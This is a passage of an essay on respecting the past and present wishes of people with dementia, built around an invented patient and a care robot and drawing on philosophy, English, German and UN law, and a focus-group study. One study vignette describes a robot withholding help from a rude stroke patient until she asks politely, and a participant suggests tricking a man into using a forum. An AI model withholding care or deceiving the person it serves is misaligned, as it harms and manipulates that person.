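Dresser also doubts that people can make an informed choice about a life they haven't experienced. Her slides for a talk, *Advance Care Planning*, list people's limited ability to predict their quality of life with dementia among the reasons for limiting advance directives. Other research supports her. *Relating to the end of life through advance care planning* found that negative images of dementia often influenced people's ideas about their future care, and that several participants with dementia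 described their future selves as helpless and insignificant. *It changes your mind* (2026) points out that most people state their wishes before or soon after a diagnosis, when they haven't yet discovered how far they may adapt.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that some people's end-of-life preferences also change over time. A directive Margo signed ten years before her diagnosis might therefore have been out of date before she became ill, and nobody could tell unless she had confirmed it in the meantime.

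*Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives in Alzheimer's* defends Dworkin by pointing out that people often make decisions without knowing how they will turn out. But people who marry or emigrate can usually reconsider once they find out what it is like. Margo can't, because by the time she experiences life with dementia, the illness has taken away her ability to reconsider.

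The objection about prediction has much less force against Anna's vegetarianism. She gave up meat because she thought it was wrong to kill animals, not because of a forecast about life with dementia, and nothing she has learned since becoming ill bears on whether it is wrong. Her conviction was also far more stable than a typical treatment preference, since she acted on it at every meal for more than forty years.

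Dresser's position still seems to favour the ham, since Anna enjoys it and doesn't remember a conviction that could make her feel guilty. But the same reasoning has troubling results in other cases. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) describes Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and lives fairly contentedly in a care home. He walks around the common areas half-undressed and has little privacy in his room. The managers tell his children that he doesn't seem to mind, but his children are disturbed because he used to think propriety and privacy were essential to a dignified life.

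If only Mr Amato's present concerns count, it is hard to say how the managers are wronging him, rather than his children or the other residents. Dresser accepted something close to this in 1986, when she called it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairment. Franklin-Hall offers a counterexample. It seems possible to harm an author with dementia by destroying the manuscript of their last book, even if they no longer remember writing it.

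### Jaworska's case for the values that remain

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts most of Dworkin's framework but disputes his claim that patients like Margo can no longer form critical interests. In her view, people value something if they can give some account of why it is good and recognise that they could be mistaken. They don't need a view of their life as a whole. While a patient can still value things in this way, their current values have authority, and the surrogate should help put them into practice. Earlier values matter only once the patient loses that ability. In later work, Jaworska lowered the threshold further, to the ability to care about something in a sustained and emotionally coherent way.

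This seems right about many people with moderate dementia, but it doesn't settle what Anna should have for lunch. "It's nice and salty" expresses a taste rather than a value. If Anna still objected to killing animals but hadn't connected ham with them, Jaworska's view would count against the ham, because she would still hold that value. In the harder version, where she knows what ham is and has lost the objection, her present outlook has authority because of the other things she still cares about, such as her privacy and her sister.

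Franklin-Hall thinks it is odd that the answer depends on those other concerns. He imagines Ms Henderson, who always gave part of her income to her church and meant to continue, but who can no longer understand that commitment because of her dementia. On Jaworska's view, whether the commitment still matters depends on whether Ms Henderson values anything else, even something unrelated to the church. Similarly, Anna's vegetarianism would lose its authority because she still cares about her sister.

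The rule's timing is also odd. Suppose Anna could still care about things at 82 but no longer could at 86. Her vegetarianism would be irrelevant to her interests for those four years and then become relevant again. A robot that followed the rule would serve her ham until her dementia became severe, and then stop.

Other philosophers think even valuing is too demanding a test. Seana Shiffrin argues that controlling one's own experiences by making choices is an important part of autonomy, so a person who can still do this has a claim to have their choices respected. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly defends some right to present autonomy because of the "sense of liberty" it gives people with dementia. A defender of Dworkin can answer that acting on a conviction matters in a different way from getting a sandwich. But a care robot handles dozens of small requests a day. If it refused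 many of them for the sake of Anna's earlier values, she would lose most of her control over her life, even if each refusal seemed justified.

### Losing a value and giving one up

Jongsma objects to treating a new outlook like Anna's as a change of mind. Her example is an athlete who can no longer run after an accident, decides that running no longer matters to him and develops new values. He chose to change his values, whereas people with dementia don't choose what they forget. Jongsma therefore concludes that what they still value should not take priority over what they valued before.

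Sergeant replies that hardly anyone chooses their values the way this argument requires. People acquire them from parents, schools and chance meetings, and others respect those values because the person affirms them. For example, Anna might never have become a vegetarian if she had grown up next door to a butcher instead of a farm with a pet pig, but nobody would have ignored her conviction for that reason.

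Sergeant supports this with a case about Carl, a 60-year-old teacher. As a teenager, Carl helped look after his grandmother until her dementia was so advanced that she no longer recognised him. He tells his doctor that if he ever reaches that stage, he doesn't want life-extending care. A few years later, a car crash erases his memories of her illness. When his doctor reminds him of his earlier wishes, he says that whether he recognises his family should no longer affect the decision. Carl didn't choose to forget, but it seems clear that his doctor should follow his new view.

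In the second version there is no crash, and Carl develops Alzheimer's disease. He loses the same memories, but he enjoys birdsong, the newspaper and other patients' company, and says he has "learned to enjoy the experiences I have left". Sergeant argues that if unchosen memory loss didn't undermine Carl's new values after the crash, it shouldn't undermine them when Alzheimer's is the cause.

The two versions differ, however, because after the crash Carl can understand his old reasons and reject them. Sergeant accepts that Carl may lack decision-making capacity in the second version, but replies that Carl can still value things and that autonomy is a matter of degree. That reply supports giving Carl's present values some weight, but not necessarily as much as after the crash. Unlike Anna's "I like it", Carl's remark about learning to enjoy what is left shows that he understands how his life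 has changed, which also makes his case easier than most.

Franklin-Hall provides a better test than whether the person chose the change. He asks whether they are "answerable" for it, meaning that they can still understand and appreciate why they held the old value, so it makes sense to ask why they gave it up. People whose youthful ideals faded without a decision are answerable in this sense. So is someone with amnesia who can understand their old reasons when someone explains them. Carl passes the test after the crash. If Anna can no longer grasp why anyone would object to eating a pig, she fails it, and Franklin-Hall would say that her old value remains hers because she never revised it.

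Unlike Dworkin and Jaworska, Franklin-Hall applies his test to one value at a time. Anna could be answerable for losing interest in opera but not for losing her objection to meat, and her present pleasures would count in either case. This leaves him without a simple rule for conflicts between them. Answerability is also a matter of degree, and a robot could easily mistake difficulty in finding words for failure to understand. Anna might appreciate a reason not to eat meat better from a photograph of a piglet than from an argument.

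Even if Anna's vegetarianism survives her illness, it isn't obvious that it still applies to her. Franklin-Hall thinks that personal ideals, such as staying faithful to a spouse, can continue to matter after a person has forgotten them. He excludes ordinary moral standards because these don't seem to apply to people who are no longer accountable for what they do. Davies, who is committed to an ethical diet, is inclined to disagree and wonders whether deep moral commitments have a stronger claim than other values. Davies thinks eating meat would still be wrong even after a person changed their mind about it.

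The answer may depend on what Anna's vegetarianism meant to her. If she thought only that people shouldn't have animals killed for food, her conviction is now mainly a reason for whoever buys the ham not to buy it. If she also wanted never to be someone who ate animals, eating the sandwich would conflict with an ideal she had for her own life. Her letters might show which it was. For example, if she once wrote that she would rather go hungry than eat meat by accident, that would be evidence that she held the ideal.

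### Whether she is still the same person

Some philosophers reject precedent autonomy because they think a person's identity depends on psychological continuity. If dementia destroys enough of someone's memory and character, they argue, the earlier person no longer exists and has no more right than a stranger to decide for the present one. Dworkin believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but admits that he would have to give up many of his conclusions if it didn't. Jeff McMahan also thinks the patient remains the same individual, but he thinks the earlier and later selves have less reason to be concerned for each other as the psychological links between them weaken.

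This objection is a poor guide to Anna's care because she has moderate dementia and still shares many memories, habits and attachments with her earlier self. The objection would also affect much more than her lunch, since a new person would not own Anna's house or have a daughter.

A change in a patient's moral convictions can also disturb other people's sense of who the patient is. Lavazza and Reichlin, two moral philosophers, discuss a Swedish case of this. Vegetarian for Life's *2. Exploring ethical dilemmas in dementia #DementiaActionWeek* (2024) describes Oscar, a committed vegan who developed Alzheimer's disease and moved into a care facility. He happened to taste meatballs, liked them, and from then on refused to eat vegetables. His wife wanted the staff to keep serving him vegan food, but a Swedish ethics committee decided that serving him meat was best.

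In Vegetarian for Life's *4. Exploring ethical dilemmas in dementia #DementiaActionWeek* (2024), Reichlin says that diet is part of a person's moral identity, including in the eyes of relatives and friends. The article also quotes the two philosophers' paper, which warns that Oscar's wife, who was also vegan, might think less of him and even refuse to see him again. The philosophers regard this as a serious risk to his own interests. That is reasonable, since Oscar would suffer if he lost her, but acting on it would make what he eats depend on how well she copes with the change. It would be fairer to Oscar to help her understand the change before restricting his diet.

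Reichlin and Lavazza think that autonomy, earlier autonomy and well-being all matter, and that their weights change as the disease progresses. Their view is more plausible than a rule that always favours the past or the present, but it would give a robot's designer little to program. Care staff sometimes decide more directly. *Before, Behind and Beyond*, a study of identity in dementia care, reports that a man who had never drunk alcohol began asking for it as his dementia advanced. The staff eventually served it to him because they accepted his present wish as a valid expression of who he was.

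### What Anna would want if she could think it through

Using a considered preference seems to let the robot avoid choosing between the Anna of 1990 and the Anna at the lunch table. It could instead estimate what she would want if she were thinking clearly. Philosophers call this an idealisation. They start with the person's actual wishes and ask what the person would want without the faults that make wishes unreliable. Hawkins names three such faults: ignorance, irrational thinking and strong emotions that soon pass. For someone with dementia, irrational thinking would include confusion.

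Some of these corrections are uncontroversial. If Anna asks for her coat because she thinks she is late for work, it helps her to know that it is Sunday and she has retired. But idealisation creates two problems when the illness has affected someone's values as well as their beliefs.

One problem is that the correction can remove the person whose wishes it is supposed to clarify. If we imagine Anna with her memory, concentration and understanding of moral arguments restored, we are describing the woman she was at 65. That woman would refuse the ham, but the lunch is for Anna as she is now. Sergeant recommends that surrogates ask what the person would want "right now" if they had the cognitive capacity to express it. This works if Anna lacks only the ability to put her wishes into words. If she has also lost the memories behind her conviction, the surrogate has to decide whether to imagine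 her with them, and that choice largely determines the answer.

The other problem is that different corrections give different answers, as these invented examples show.

| Correction | What Anna might say about the ham |
|---|---|
| Tell her that ham is meat from a pig | "I know. I like it." |
| Wait until she has eaten something and is calm | "No thank you, I'm full." |
| Restore her memory of why she gave up meat | "I don't eat that." |
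| Show her healthy self the life she has now | "Let her have it, if it cheers her up." |

Every row is a reasonable interpretation of "what Anna would want on reflection". If a designer tells a language model to estimate her considered preferences but does not specify the corrections, the model is left to choose among these interpretations.

Franklin-Hall proposes a version of the last row. A carer should imagine the person as they were just before the illness, watching their present life and sympathising with what matters to them now. The carer then asks what that earlier person would want if they were about to take the present person's place. This has an advantage over asking what the healthy Anna believed, because the imagined Anna would learn something about dementia that the healthy Anna couldn't have known. Franklin-Hall acknowledges that his method may seem to favour the past, but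 argues that only the unimpaired person could consider both points of view.

The weakness is that someone else has to make up the answer. Anna's daughter might imagine her mother being horrified, while the paid carer might imagine her laughing and asking for mustard, and nothing that happens later could show which of them was right. It would work much better to ask people themselves, while they are well or in the early stages of dementia, "If you ask for meat one day and no longer remember why you gave it up, what should we do?" Their answer would also be the kind of actual decision Dworkin requires. Vegetarian for Life suggests wording for such a decision, in which the person asks carers to consider offering mock meat if the person appears to want meat and their capacity is in doubt.

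Anna can no longer answer that question fully, but the robot can actually make some corrections instead of imagining them. It can tell her what ham is, wait until she is calm, and ask again on another day. The answers she gives will be her own, but any further correction would rely on someone's theory about her.

Reminding someone of her earlier values can put pressure on her, even if the reminder is true. The charity Vegetarian for Life describes Mrs F, a 75-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who changed her mind about things that had once been extremely important to her. Her husband kept reminding her of her earlier wishes, but her carers did not. The charity asks whether such reminders are helpful or coercive, but does not answer. One reminder gives Anna information she may want. If the robot said "But you're a vegetarian" every time she asked for ham, she might stop asking just to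 end the conversation, and the robot would wrongly record that her old value had returned.

### Questions for a designer

None of the theories settles every case, but together they suggest what a designer should have the robot find out. The table applies five questions to the version of Anna's case in which she knows what ham is and still wants it.

| Question | Anna and the ham |
|---|---|
| Is the wish recurrent? | Yes, she has asked on several clear mornings |
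| Does she give a reason? | Only that she likes the taste |
| Does she show distress? | Not when she eats ham, and she has not yet had to go without it |
| Was the old value central to her life? | Yes, she refused meat at her own wedding and wrote about it for forty years |
| Can anyone undo the act? | She can have something else tomorrow, but nobody can undo her having eaten meat |

A recurrent wish is less likely to be a passing mood, but a reason for it would be stronger evidence that Anna's values had changed. If she said, "I've worried about animals all my life and I'm tired of it," she would show that she understood her old conviction and had given it up. Even Franklin-Hall would then have grounds to treat her new view as a genuine revision.

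Distress can be a reason to follow either a person's earlier values or their present wishes. Vegetarian for Life reports that a woman with dementia, who had been vegetarian for more than 60 years, became distressed when a care home repeatedly served her meat and fish. Her distress suggests that she still objected to eating them. Oscar, by contrast, refused to eat the vegetables he was used to. Davies argues that a vegan diet usually does no harm to someone who has forgotten their convictions, so respecting those convictions involves little sacrifice, but accepts that the sacrifice becomes serious if the person will eat only the food they once rejected.

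The robot should have more evidence before it acts on a wish if the result can't be undone. Franklin-Hall's Ms Bell, who has dementia, happily gives her neighbours heirlooms that she had always meant to keep in the family, and her daughter may never get them back. A wrong decision about ham would matter less, but it would still be a real loss if Anna's ideal was never to eat an animal again.

For Anna, plant-based ham is the best first option because it may satisfy her present taste without going against her old conviction. The robot should describe it truthfully, since calling it ham would mean deceiving her several times a week. If she enjoys it, nobody has to decide whether her present wish or her old conviction should take priority. If she pushes it away, keeps asking for real ham and starts to skip lunch, the case for giving her ham becomes strong, but people, not the robot, should make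 that decision.

Anna's modesty is an easier case. If she stopped minding who saw her undressed, she would still lose nothing if the robot stayed outside and the carer kept the bathroom door shut, so no present wish would conflict with her lifelong modesty.

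## What the law says about whose wishes prevail

Carers have to act every day, so they can't leave the conflict between Anna's past and present wishes open, as philosophers can. Lawmakers and judges have had to give them rules, which differ between England and Wales, Germany, and the United Nations. Nobody wrote these rules for robots, but a designer could adapt each of them.

### The checklist in England and Wales

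In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs decisions for people who can't make their own. Everyone has to assume that Anna can decide for herself unless someone shows that she can't. They must take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she lacks capacity, and they can't draw that conclusion merely because her decision is unwise.

Under the Act, Anna lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of her mind or brain deprives her of even one of the abilities needed to make it, such as weighing information. A diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease alone is not enough to show this. Carers may explain things with pictures or simple words, and she needs to remember the explanation only for a short time. If she can weigh being clean against being cold and say which matters more to her, the decision is hers, even if she forgets the conversation by bedtime.

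Compassion in Dying's *Making decisions in someone's best interests* notes that even someone with advanced dementia may be able to choose what to eat that day. If Anna knows what ham is and has the capacity to choose it, nobody has to weigh her choice against her forty years as a vegetarian. Unlike Dworkin's threshold, the Act's test doesn't depend on whether a choice is consistent with the person's past.

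The legal test for capacity gives a yes or no for each decision, whereas choice reliability can take any value. A court decides a disputed case on the balance of probabilities, so if a robot put the probability that Anna lacked capacity at 40%, it should treat the decision as hers rather than give her choice 40% less weight.

If Anna can't make a decision, whoever makes it for her must act in her best interests. The explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* state that it leaves this term undefined because it covers such a wide range of decisions. Instead, section 4 lists what the decision-maker has to consider:

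- whether Anna is likely to regain capacity for this decision, and when
- her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity
- the beliefs and values that would probably influence her if she had capacity
- anything else she would probably take into account
- the views of her carers, her attorney and anyone she has named, where it is practicable and appropriate to consult them.

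The decision-maker must also involve Anna as far as possible and consider whether a less restrictive option would work just as well. A surrogate would need much of this evidence for substituted judgement, but here the decision-maker weighs it in judging her overall good.

The Act assigns no weights to the factors on its list. A designer who programmed the robot to give 40% of the weight to present wishes and 30% to lifelong values would be inventing those numbers, and a language model told to "apply section 4" would also have to use some weighting that isn't in the Act. The robot would follow the Act more closely if it collected evidence under each heading and gave it to the person who has to decide.

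An advance decision lets a person refuse medical treatment in advance, and an attorney's powers are subject to it. If Anna had written "never give me meat" or "no man may wash me", her statement would not be an advance decision, because it would not refuse medical treatment. Her carers would have to consider it as part of the checklist, but it would not bind them, whereas under Dworkin's precedent autonomy it would.

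### A present wish that outweighed survival

The Court of Protection's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015) shows how much a present wish can count. Mr B was 73 and had a severely infected leg. The judge, quoted in Mental Health Law Online's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B [2015] EWCOP 60*, said that Mr B would soon die without an amputation, possibly within days, but might live for a few years with one. Mr B refused the operation, but he lacked the capacity to decide because of a long-standing mental illness.

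The judge, Peter Jackson, went to meet Mr B. Series (2016), in *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions*, notes that the judge gave significant weight to Mr B's wishes and feelings. He concluded that amputating Mr B's foot against his will would not be in his best interests. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Court of Protection upholds the right of a confused, lonely man* (2015), the judge saw "fierce independence" as Mr B's core quality and accepted that Mr B felt it was under attack.

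Irwin Mitchell's *Mental incapacity* draws from the case the general principle that a person's wishes should not automatically count for less because the person lacks capacity, even if the illness has influenced those wishes.

This principle limits how a robot may use β. A low β is a reason to doubt whether Anna's evening "no" shows what she wants. But if other evidence makes it clear that she doesn't want a shower, her dementia gives the robot no further reason to discount that wish. A program that multiplied the weight of all her evening wishes by 0.2 would treat uncertainty about what she wants as a reason to give her wishes less importance.

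The case doesn't create a rule that present wishes always win, and another judge could reach a different conclusion about another patient.

### When contentment counts as consent

On 2 June 2026, the UK Supreme Court went further on whether someone who lacks capacity can consent to being confined. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids depriving anyone of their liberty except in certain circumstances and through a lawful procedure. It also entitles anyone who is detained to a quick court review of their detention.

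In *Cheshire West* (2014), the same court had ruled on the living arrangements of three people who lacked capacity. The majority held that people are deprived of their liberty if they are under continuous supervision and control and are not free to leave. Lawyers understood the decision to mean that a person without capacity could not validly consent to such arrangements, however happy they seemed. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* (2026) reports that applications to authorise such arrangements then rose sharply.

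The UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) summarises its ruling that Northern Ireland's health minister could issue a code of practice under which people without capacity can consent through their current wishes and feelings. All seven justices agreed to overrule *Cheshire West*. They held that a person can validly consent if they have a basic awareness of their living arrangements and can communicate whether they are happy with them. If there is serious doubt about the person's feelings, nobody should infer consent.

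The justices also rejected the 2014 test of confinement. Courts must now look at the person's whole situation, including how long the restrictions last, how they affect the person, what they are for and how normal the setting is. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) explain in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that if someone lives in their own home, as they wish to, restrictions would have to be more severe to count as a deprivation of liberty. The court's example was a combination of restraint, medication and seclusion.

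Suppose Anna's robot watches her front door day and night and alerts a neighbour whenever she approaches it, and the neighbour always brings her back. Under *Cheshire West*, this arrangement could well have been a deprivation of liberty if public officials knew about it. It is now less likely to be one if Anna is content at home. If she keeps trying to leave and protests when the neighbour stops her, her objection counts strongly towards finding a deprivation of liberty.

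The ruling is about deprivation of liberty, so it doesn't settle whether Anna should have a shower, take a tablet or eat ham. Kelly and colleagues point out that the standard for this kind of consent is lower than the Mental Capacity Act's test of capacity. A designer who applied this lower standard to every care decision could treat a contented expression as agreement to almost anything.

Critics fear that carers will mistake quiet compliance for agreement. *The Discipline of Reasons* (Wells, 2026) argues that people who merely appear content with their confinement now lose a protection that dates back to Magna Carta. The charities Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society, which took part in the case, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation" (response listed in Hall, 2026, *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*). Others welcomed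 the ruling. In an article included in the Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Commentary on the UK Supreme Court case about deprivation of liberty*, Lorraine Currie, a mental capacity consultant, describes it as a chance to return to common sense.

The charities argued that it is often very hard to tell what people without capacity feel about their care. The justices acknowledged this difficulty in a passage reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026). But they thought it would be arbitrary to ignore the views of everyone without capacity because some struggle to express theirs. They also noted that compliance may carry less weight if the person is taking sedatives that could suppress objections.

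That is a good reason to listen to people who can express a view, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about silence. The minister's draft code required more than acquiescence. But the justices also accepted that someone in a secure care home can consent tacitly if they understand their situation and have a realistic opportunity to object but don't. It will often be hard to tell that person from someone who has given up objecting.

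A care robot could make it harder to tell whether someone objects to being kept indoors. Suppose Anna tries the front door at four o'clock and the robot distracts her by playing her favourite songs. By five she has forgotten that she wanted to go out, and a visiting social worker finds her humming in her chair. She is content at that moment, but the robot helped to produce the mood that the social worker may treat as evidence. The robot should therefore log every attempt to leave, its response and any sedatives she had taken, and never record a lack of protest as agreement.

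### The UN's case against best interests

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities concerns equal recognition before the law. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 1* (2014), interprets it in a way that would require major changes to the English system. The committee distinguishes mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions, from legal capacity, the ability to hold and exercise rights. Mental capacity varies from person to person, but the committee holds that everyone has legal capacity and that poor decision-making skills never justify taking it away.

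The committee therefore rejects tests that ask whether a person can understand and weigh information. It argues that they discriminate against disabled people and rely on the assumption that an assessor can accurately judge how someone's mind works. Under its approach, Anna would be entitled to support in making and communicating her decisions. If others still could not establish what she wanted after significant efforts, they would have to act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than her best interests.

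For a robot, this would mean first helping Anna to express herself, for example with pictures, gestures and repeated conversations, and interpreting her wishes only when those fail. The committee also wants protection against undue influence, which it recognises by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. So the robot would not be allowed to falsely tell Anna that the doctor was coming, or to warn her that her daughter would be angry.

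One objection is that will and preferences can conflict. If "will" includes Anna's lifelong conviction about animals and "preferences" include her liking for ham, the committee's phrase covers both without ranking them, so it doesn't settle whether her earlier or present values should prevail.

Another objection is that people who interpret Anna's will, like those who assess her capacity, must judge what is going on in her mind. If the committee doubts that assessors can do this, it should have similar doubts about interpreters. The committee could reply that the consequences are different, because a mistaken interpreter can try again, while a person who fails a capacity test loses the right to decide. That reply is fair in principle, but less reassuring if her carers have already acted on the mistake.

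The hardest case is when following a person's wishes would put them in serious danger. The committee says safeguards must respect the right to take risks and make mistakes, but it also wants to protect people's lives and physical integrity. These aims conflict if Anna refuses all washing, develops an infected sore and can't believe that she has one. Her refusal is clear, so nobody can claim that her preference is impossible to determine. Following it could seriously harm her, but overriding it would bring back something very like a best-interests decision.

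### Germany puts wishes first

German law now starts from the person's wishes but makes an exception for serious danger. The rule is in section 1821 of the Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2023, which Deinert's *Synopse BGB* shows beside the section it replaced. The rule applies to custodians, whom a court appoints to support or represent adults who can't manage their legal affairs because of illness or disability.

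A custodian has to find out what the person wants and follow it. Wishes from before the custodian's appointment count too, unless the person evidently no longer wants to hold to them. There are two exceptions:

- Following the wish would seriously endanger the person or their property, and because of illness or disability they can't recognise the danger or can't act on that understanding.
- The custodian could not reasonably be expected to follow the wish.

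If the danger exception applies, or the custodian can't find out what the person wants, the custodian has to work out the person's presumed will rather than simply do what seems best. This must be based on concrete evidence, such as earlier statements, ethical or religious convictions and other personal values. Relatives and other people the person trusts should have a chance to contribute.

Under the old law, a custodian could refuse a wish that went against the person's welfare. If Anna wanted to sleep in her armchair and it made her back stiff, that might have been enough reason to refuse. A custodian would now have to show that sleeping there put her in serious danger and that her illness kept her from recognizing or avoiding that danger.

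The German government's bill in parliament was meant to write article 12 more clearly into the law. Presumed will is close to the committee's "best interpretation" standard. Dethloff and Leven's *Country report Germany* describes the person's wishes and presumed will as the overriding yardstick. But German law still allows substitute decisions when they are unavoidable, whereas the committee wants to abolish systems of substitute decision-making altogether.

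Section 1821 is the easiest of the three approaches to turn into instructions for a robot. The robot would follow Anna's wish unless there was serious danger that she couldn't recognise or avoid, in which case a person would decide what she would have wanted. Someone would have to define "serious", and a cautious manufacturer could define it so broadly that the exception usually applied. The second exception is meant for human custodians. It might excuse Anna's daughter from driving over at three in the morning to help with a bath, but a robot couldn't refuse because it was tired.

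If Anna says, "I used to care about that, but I don't any more," she evidently no longer wants to hold to her old wish. The provision about earlier wishes doesn't make clear whether the same applies if she has forgotten that she ever had it.

### Anna's shower under the three approaches

The table applies the English Act, the German rule and the UN committee's interpretation to three invented versions of Anna's refusal. It assumes she lacks the capacity to decide about washing at seven in the evening. The German column uses a rule written for custodians, who deal with legal affairs rather than hands-on care. The 2026 ruling on confinement has no column because a shower isn't a deprivation of liberty.

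| Situation at 7 p.m. | England and Wales | Germany | UN committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna refuses, and missing one shower will do no harm | Probably wait until morning, when she may be able to decide | Follow her refusal | Follow her refusal and offer support |
| She refuses, but that morning she clearly asked for help to keep to her evening shower | Weigh both wishes | Follow the refusal if she evidently no longer wants what she asked for | Depends on whether she said the request should apply when she refuses |
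| She has refused all washing for ten days and can't believe that her skin is infected | Someone may help her wash despite her refusal if it is in her best interests | Set the refusal aside if the danger is serious, then follow her presumed will | Keep offering support, with no best-interests override |

In the first situation, Anna goes to bed unwashed under all three approaches, but for different reasons. The English decision-maker has concluded that waiting is better for her, while under the German rule her refusal is enough by itself. The outcomes could differ if Anna never became clear-headed again and preferred to wash once a week. An English decision-maker could still conclude that washing twice a week would be better for her, but a German custodian would need evidence of serious danger before overriding her preference.

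The second situation is the most difficult. Under the English checklist, the morning request is a past wish, and it would count for more if Anna had written it down while she had capacity. The UN committee thinks people should decide for themselves when an advance instruction takes effect. If Anna had said, "When I'm tired I'll say no, but ask me once more," the robot could ask once more without going against either wish. It would be far from clear that anyone should obey an instruction like "Make me."

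In the third situation, the English Act allows carers to use restraint only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm and if the restraint is proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Restraint includes threatening force to make someone do something they resist. Anna's robot can't drag her to the bathroom, but a message such as "If you don't wash, someone will come and make you" could be such a threat, and the people who wrote or approved the wording might have to answer for it.

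The German rule would also affect how Anna washed. She was fastidious and modest, so her presumed will would probably be to have the infection treated while staying covered, perhaps by washing with a flannel and the help of a woman she knows. An English decision-maker could choose the same thing, since the checklist includes her values, but could also give more weight to a nurse's view that a full shower would clean the wound better.

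### Who can hold legal authority

In England and Wales, Anna has authority over every decision she can make herself. While she had capacity, she could also give another adult a lasting power of attorney. The document must be registered, and it gives the attorney authority only over the matters it covers. If Anna's daughter is her attorney only for property and financial affairs, that role gives her no authority over Anna's showers. An attorney for personal welfare can act only when Anna lacks capacity for the decision, or when the attorney reasonably believes that she does, and must follow the best-interests checklist.

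A court can also appoint a deputy to make decisions for Anna. Her paid carer doesn't need a court appointment to provide ordinary care. The Act protects carers from liability if they take reasonable steps to find out whether she has capacity, and reasonably believe that she lacks it and that their actions are in her best interests. That protection generally doesn't cover acts that conflict with a valid decision by her attorney or deputy.

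In Germany, a court may not appoint a custodian for anything that an attorney, meaning someone who holds the person's power of attorney, can handle equally well. If there are concrete signs that the attorney is ignoring the person's declared or presumed will, and the person is too ill to enforce their own rights, the court appoints someone to supervise the attorney. Custodians are normally individuals. If no individual can do the job adequately, the court can appoint an approved association, which assigns the work to particular people, or as a last resort a public authority.

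People with close ties to an organisation that cares for the person generally can't be custodians, unless there is no concrete risk of a conflict of interest. An employee of a company that provided both Anna's home care and her robot would therefore be a doubtful choice.

A robot can't hold any of these positions because it is not an individual aged 18 or over, a trust corporation, an approved association or a public authority. Anna's daughter also can't hand over her authority by telling the robot to "decide about washing from now on", because English law doesn't allow an attorney to appoint a substitute or successor.

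The robot's assessment of Anna's capacity can't replace a carer's own reasonable belief either. A carer who went ahead only because a screen displayed "lacks capacity" might struggle to show that she had taken reasonable steps to check. The robot would be more useful if it reported that Anna could explain the difference between a shower and a flannel at ten this morning, but couldn't at seven this evening after two attempts with pictures.

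## Dividing authority between the person, family, carers and makers

The law settles who may make certain decisions for Anna, but it leaves much of the robot's daily behaviour to the people around her. Her daughter would like her to shower every evening, while her paid carer has to reach the next client on time. Before Anna ever saw the robot, its maker had chosen how often it repeats a prompt. All three influence how the robot prompts her at seven o'clock, so they need to know which decisions are theirs.

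### How people settled four disputes about a robot

*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) examines how 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK would handle disagreements over a robotic companion for older people living alone. They met in 21 focus groups, each made up of older people, informal carers such as relatives and friends, or paid carers. The study was part of ACCOMPANY, a European project to develop such a companion based on Care-O-bot 3, a mobile robot with an arm.

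The researchers had proposed six values for care robots: autonomy, safety, independence, privacy, social connectedness and enablement (helping people gain or regain everyday abilities). They had also argued that autonomy should override the other five. To find out whether participants would reach the same view unprompted, the researchers asked them to discuss four stories in which the values conflict.

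| Person | The dispute | How participants tended to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Marie, 78 | The robot urges her to walk so that her leg ulcers heal. She stays in her chair and tells the nurse that she is moving more. | The robot may encourage her for a limited time, but she decides. |
| Frank, 89 | He talks about fishing with one old friend. His daughter wants the robot to get him to join an online forum. | Coax him to try the forum, then accept his answer. |
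| Nina, 70 | She has been rude since a stroke. The robot withholds help until she asks politely. | A robot should not try to change what she is like. |
| Louis, 75 | He falls about once a week and plays online poker. His daughters-in-law want the robot to report every fall and block the poker site. | The robot should call for help if he can't get up, even against his wishes. Relatives may not restrict his spending to protect an inheritance. |

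Participants mostly looked for an agreement both sides could accept. One suggested giving Frank a "taste" of the forum and stopping if he didn't like it. Another proposed opening it on his screen and pretending it was an accident.

The groups differed in how much they would concede. Older people looked for compromises, and tended to think the older person's wishes should prevail if nobody could find one. Informal carers relied on persuasion but accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers talked about negotiation and were the least willing to settle in the older person's favour. One said accepting fall alerts was the "bare minimum" if Louis wanted carers to keep supporting him at home. Paid carers also pointed out that they had to share their time fairly among their clients.

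Many participants doubted that a robot could persuade or negotiate as a person does, and wanted a human go-between. They also based their judgements on the role they gave the robot. They thought a servant should do as the user said, but a robot more like a nurse should not help Louis gamble, because nurses don't suggest a game of poker. However, participants changed the robot's role from one dispute to another, so they may sometimes have chosen the role to fit a judgement they had already made.

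Some participants imagined that the user had agreed to the robot's rules before it arrived, and argued that the user should keep to them. Draper and Sorell develop this idea, proposing that before a robot arrives, the provider should explain what it can do, ask which functions would be useful and say how the user can refuse or withdraw. The user could have a trial period with the robot and another without it. If the user repeatedly broke the agreement, the provider would hold an interview, after which the user might cooperate, renegotiate or give up the robot.

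Overall, participants put autonomy ahead of everything except protection from serious harm. This is useful evidence of how people reason about such disputes, but it doesn't show how common each view is, because Draper and Sorell didn't try to count. They also acknowledge that they wrote the stories to bring out their own six values, which made it less likely that participants would raise others.

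### What changes when the person has dementia

The project's intended user was "cognitively able", although their memory might be starting to decline. Participants recognised that failing mental abilities could be a reason to give a person's choices less weight, especially if a choice was risky or needed the help of a reluctant carer. They did not have to say how much less in any of the four stories.

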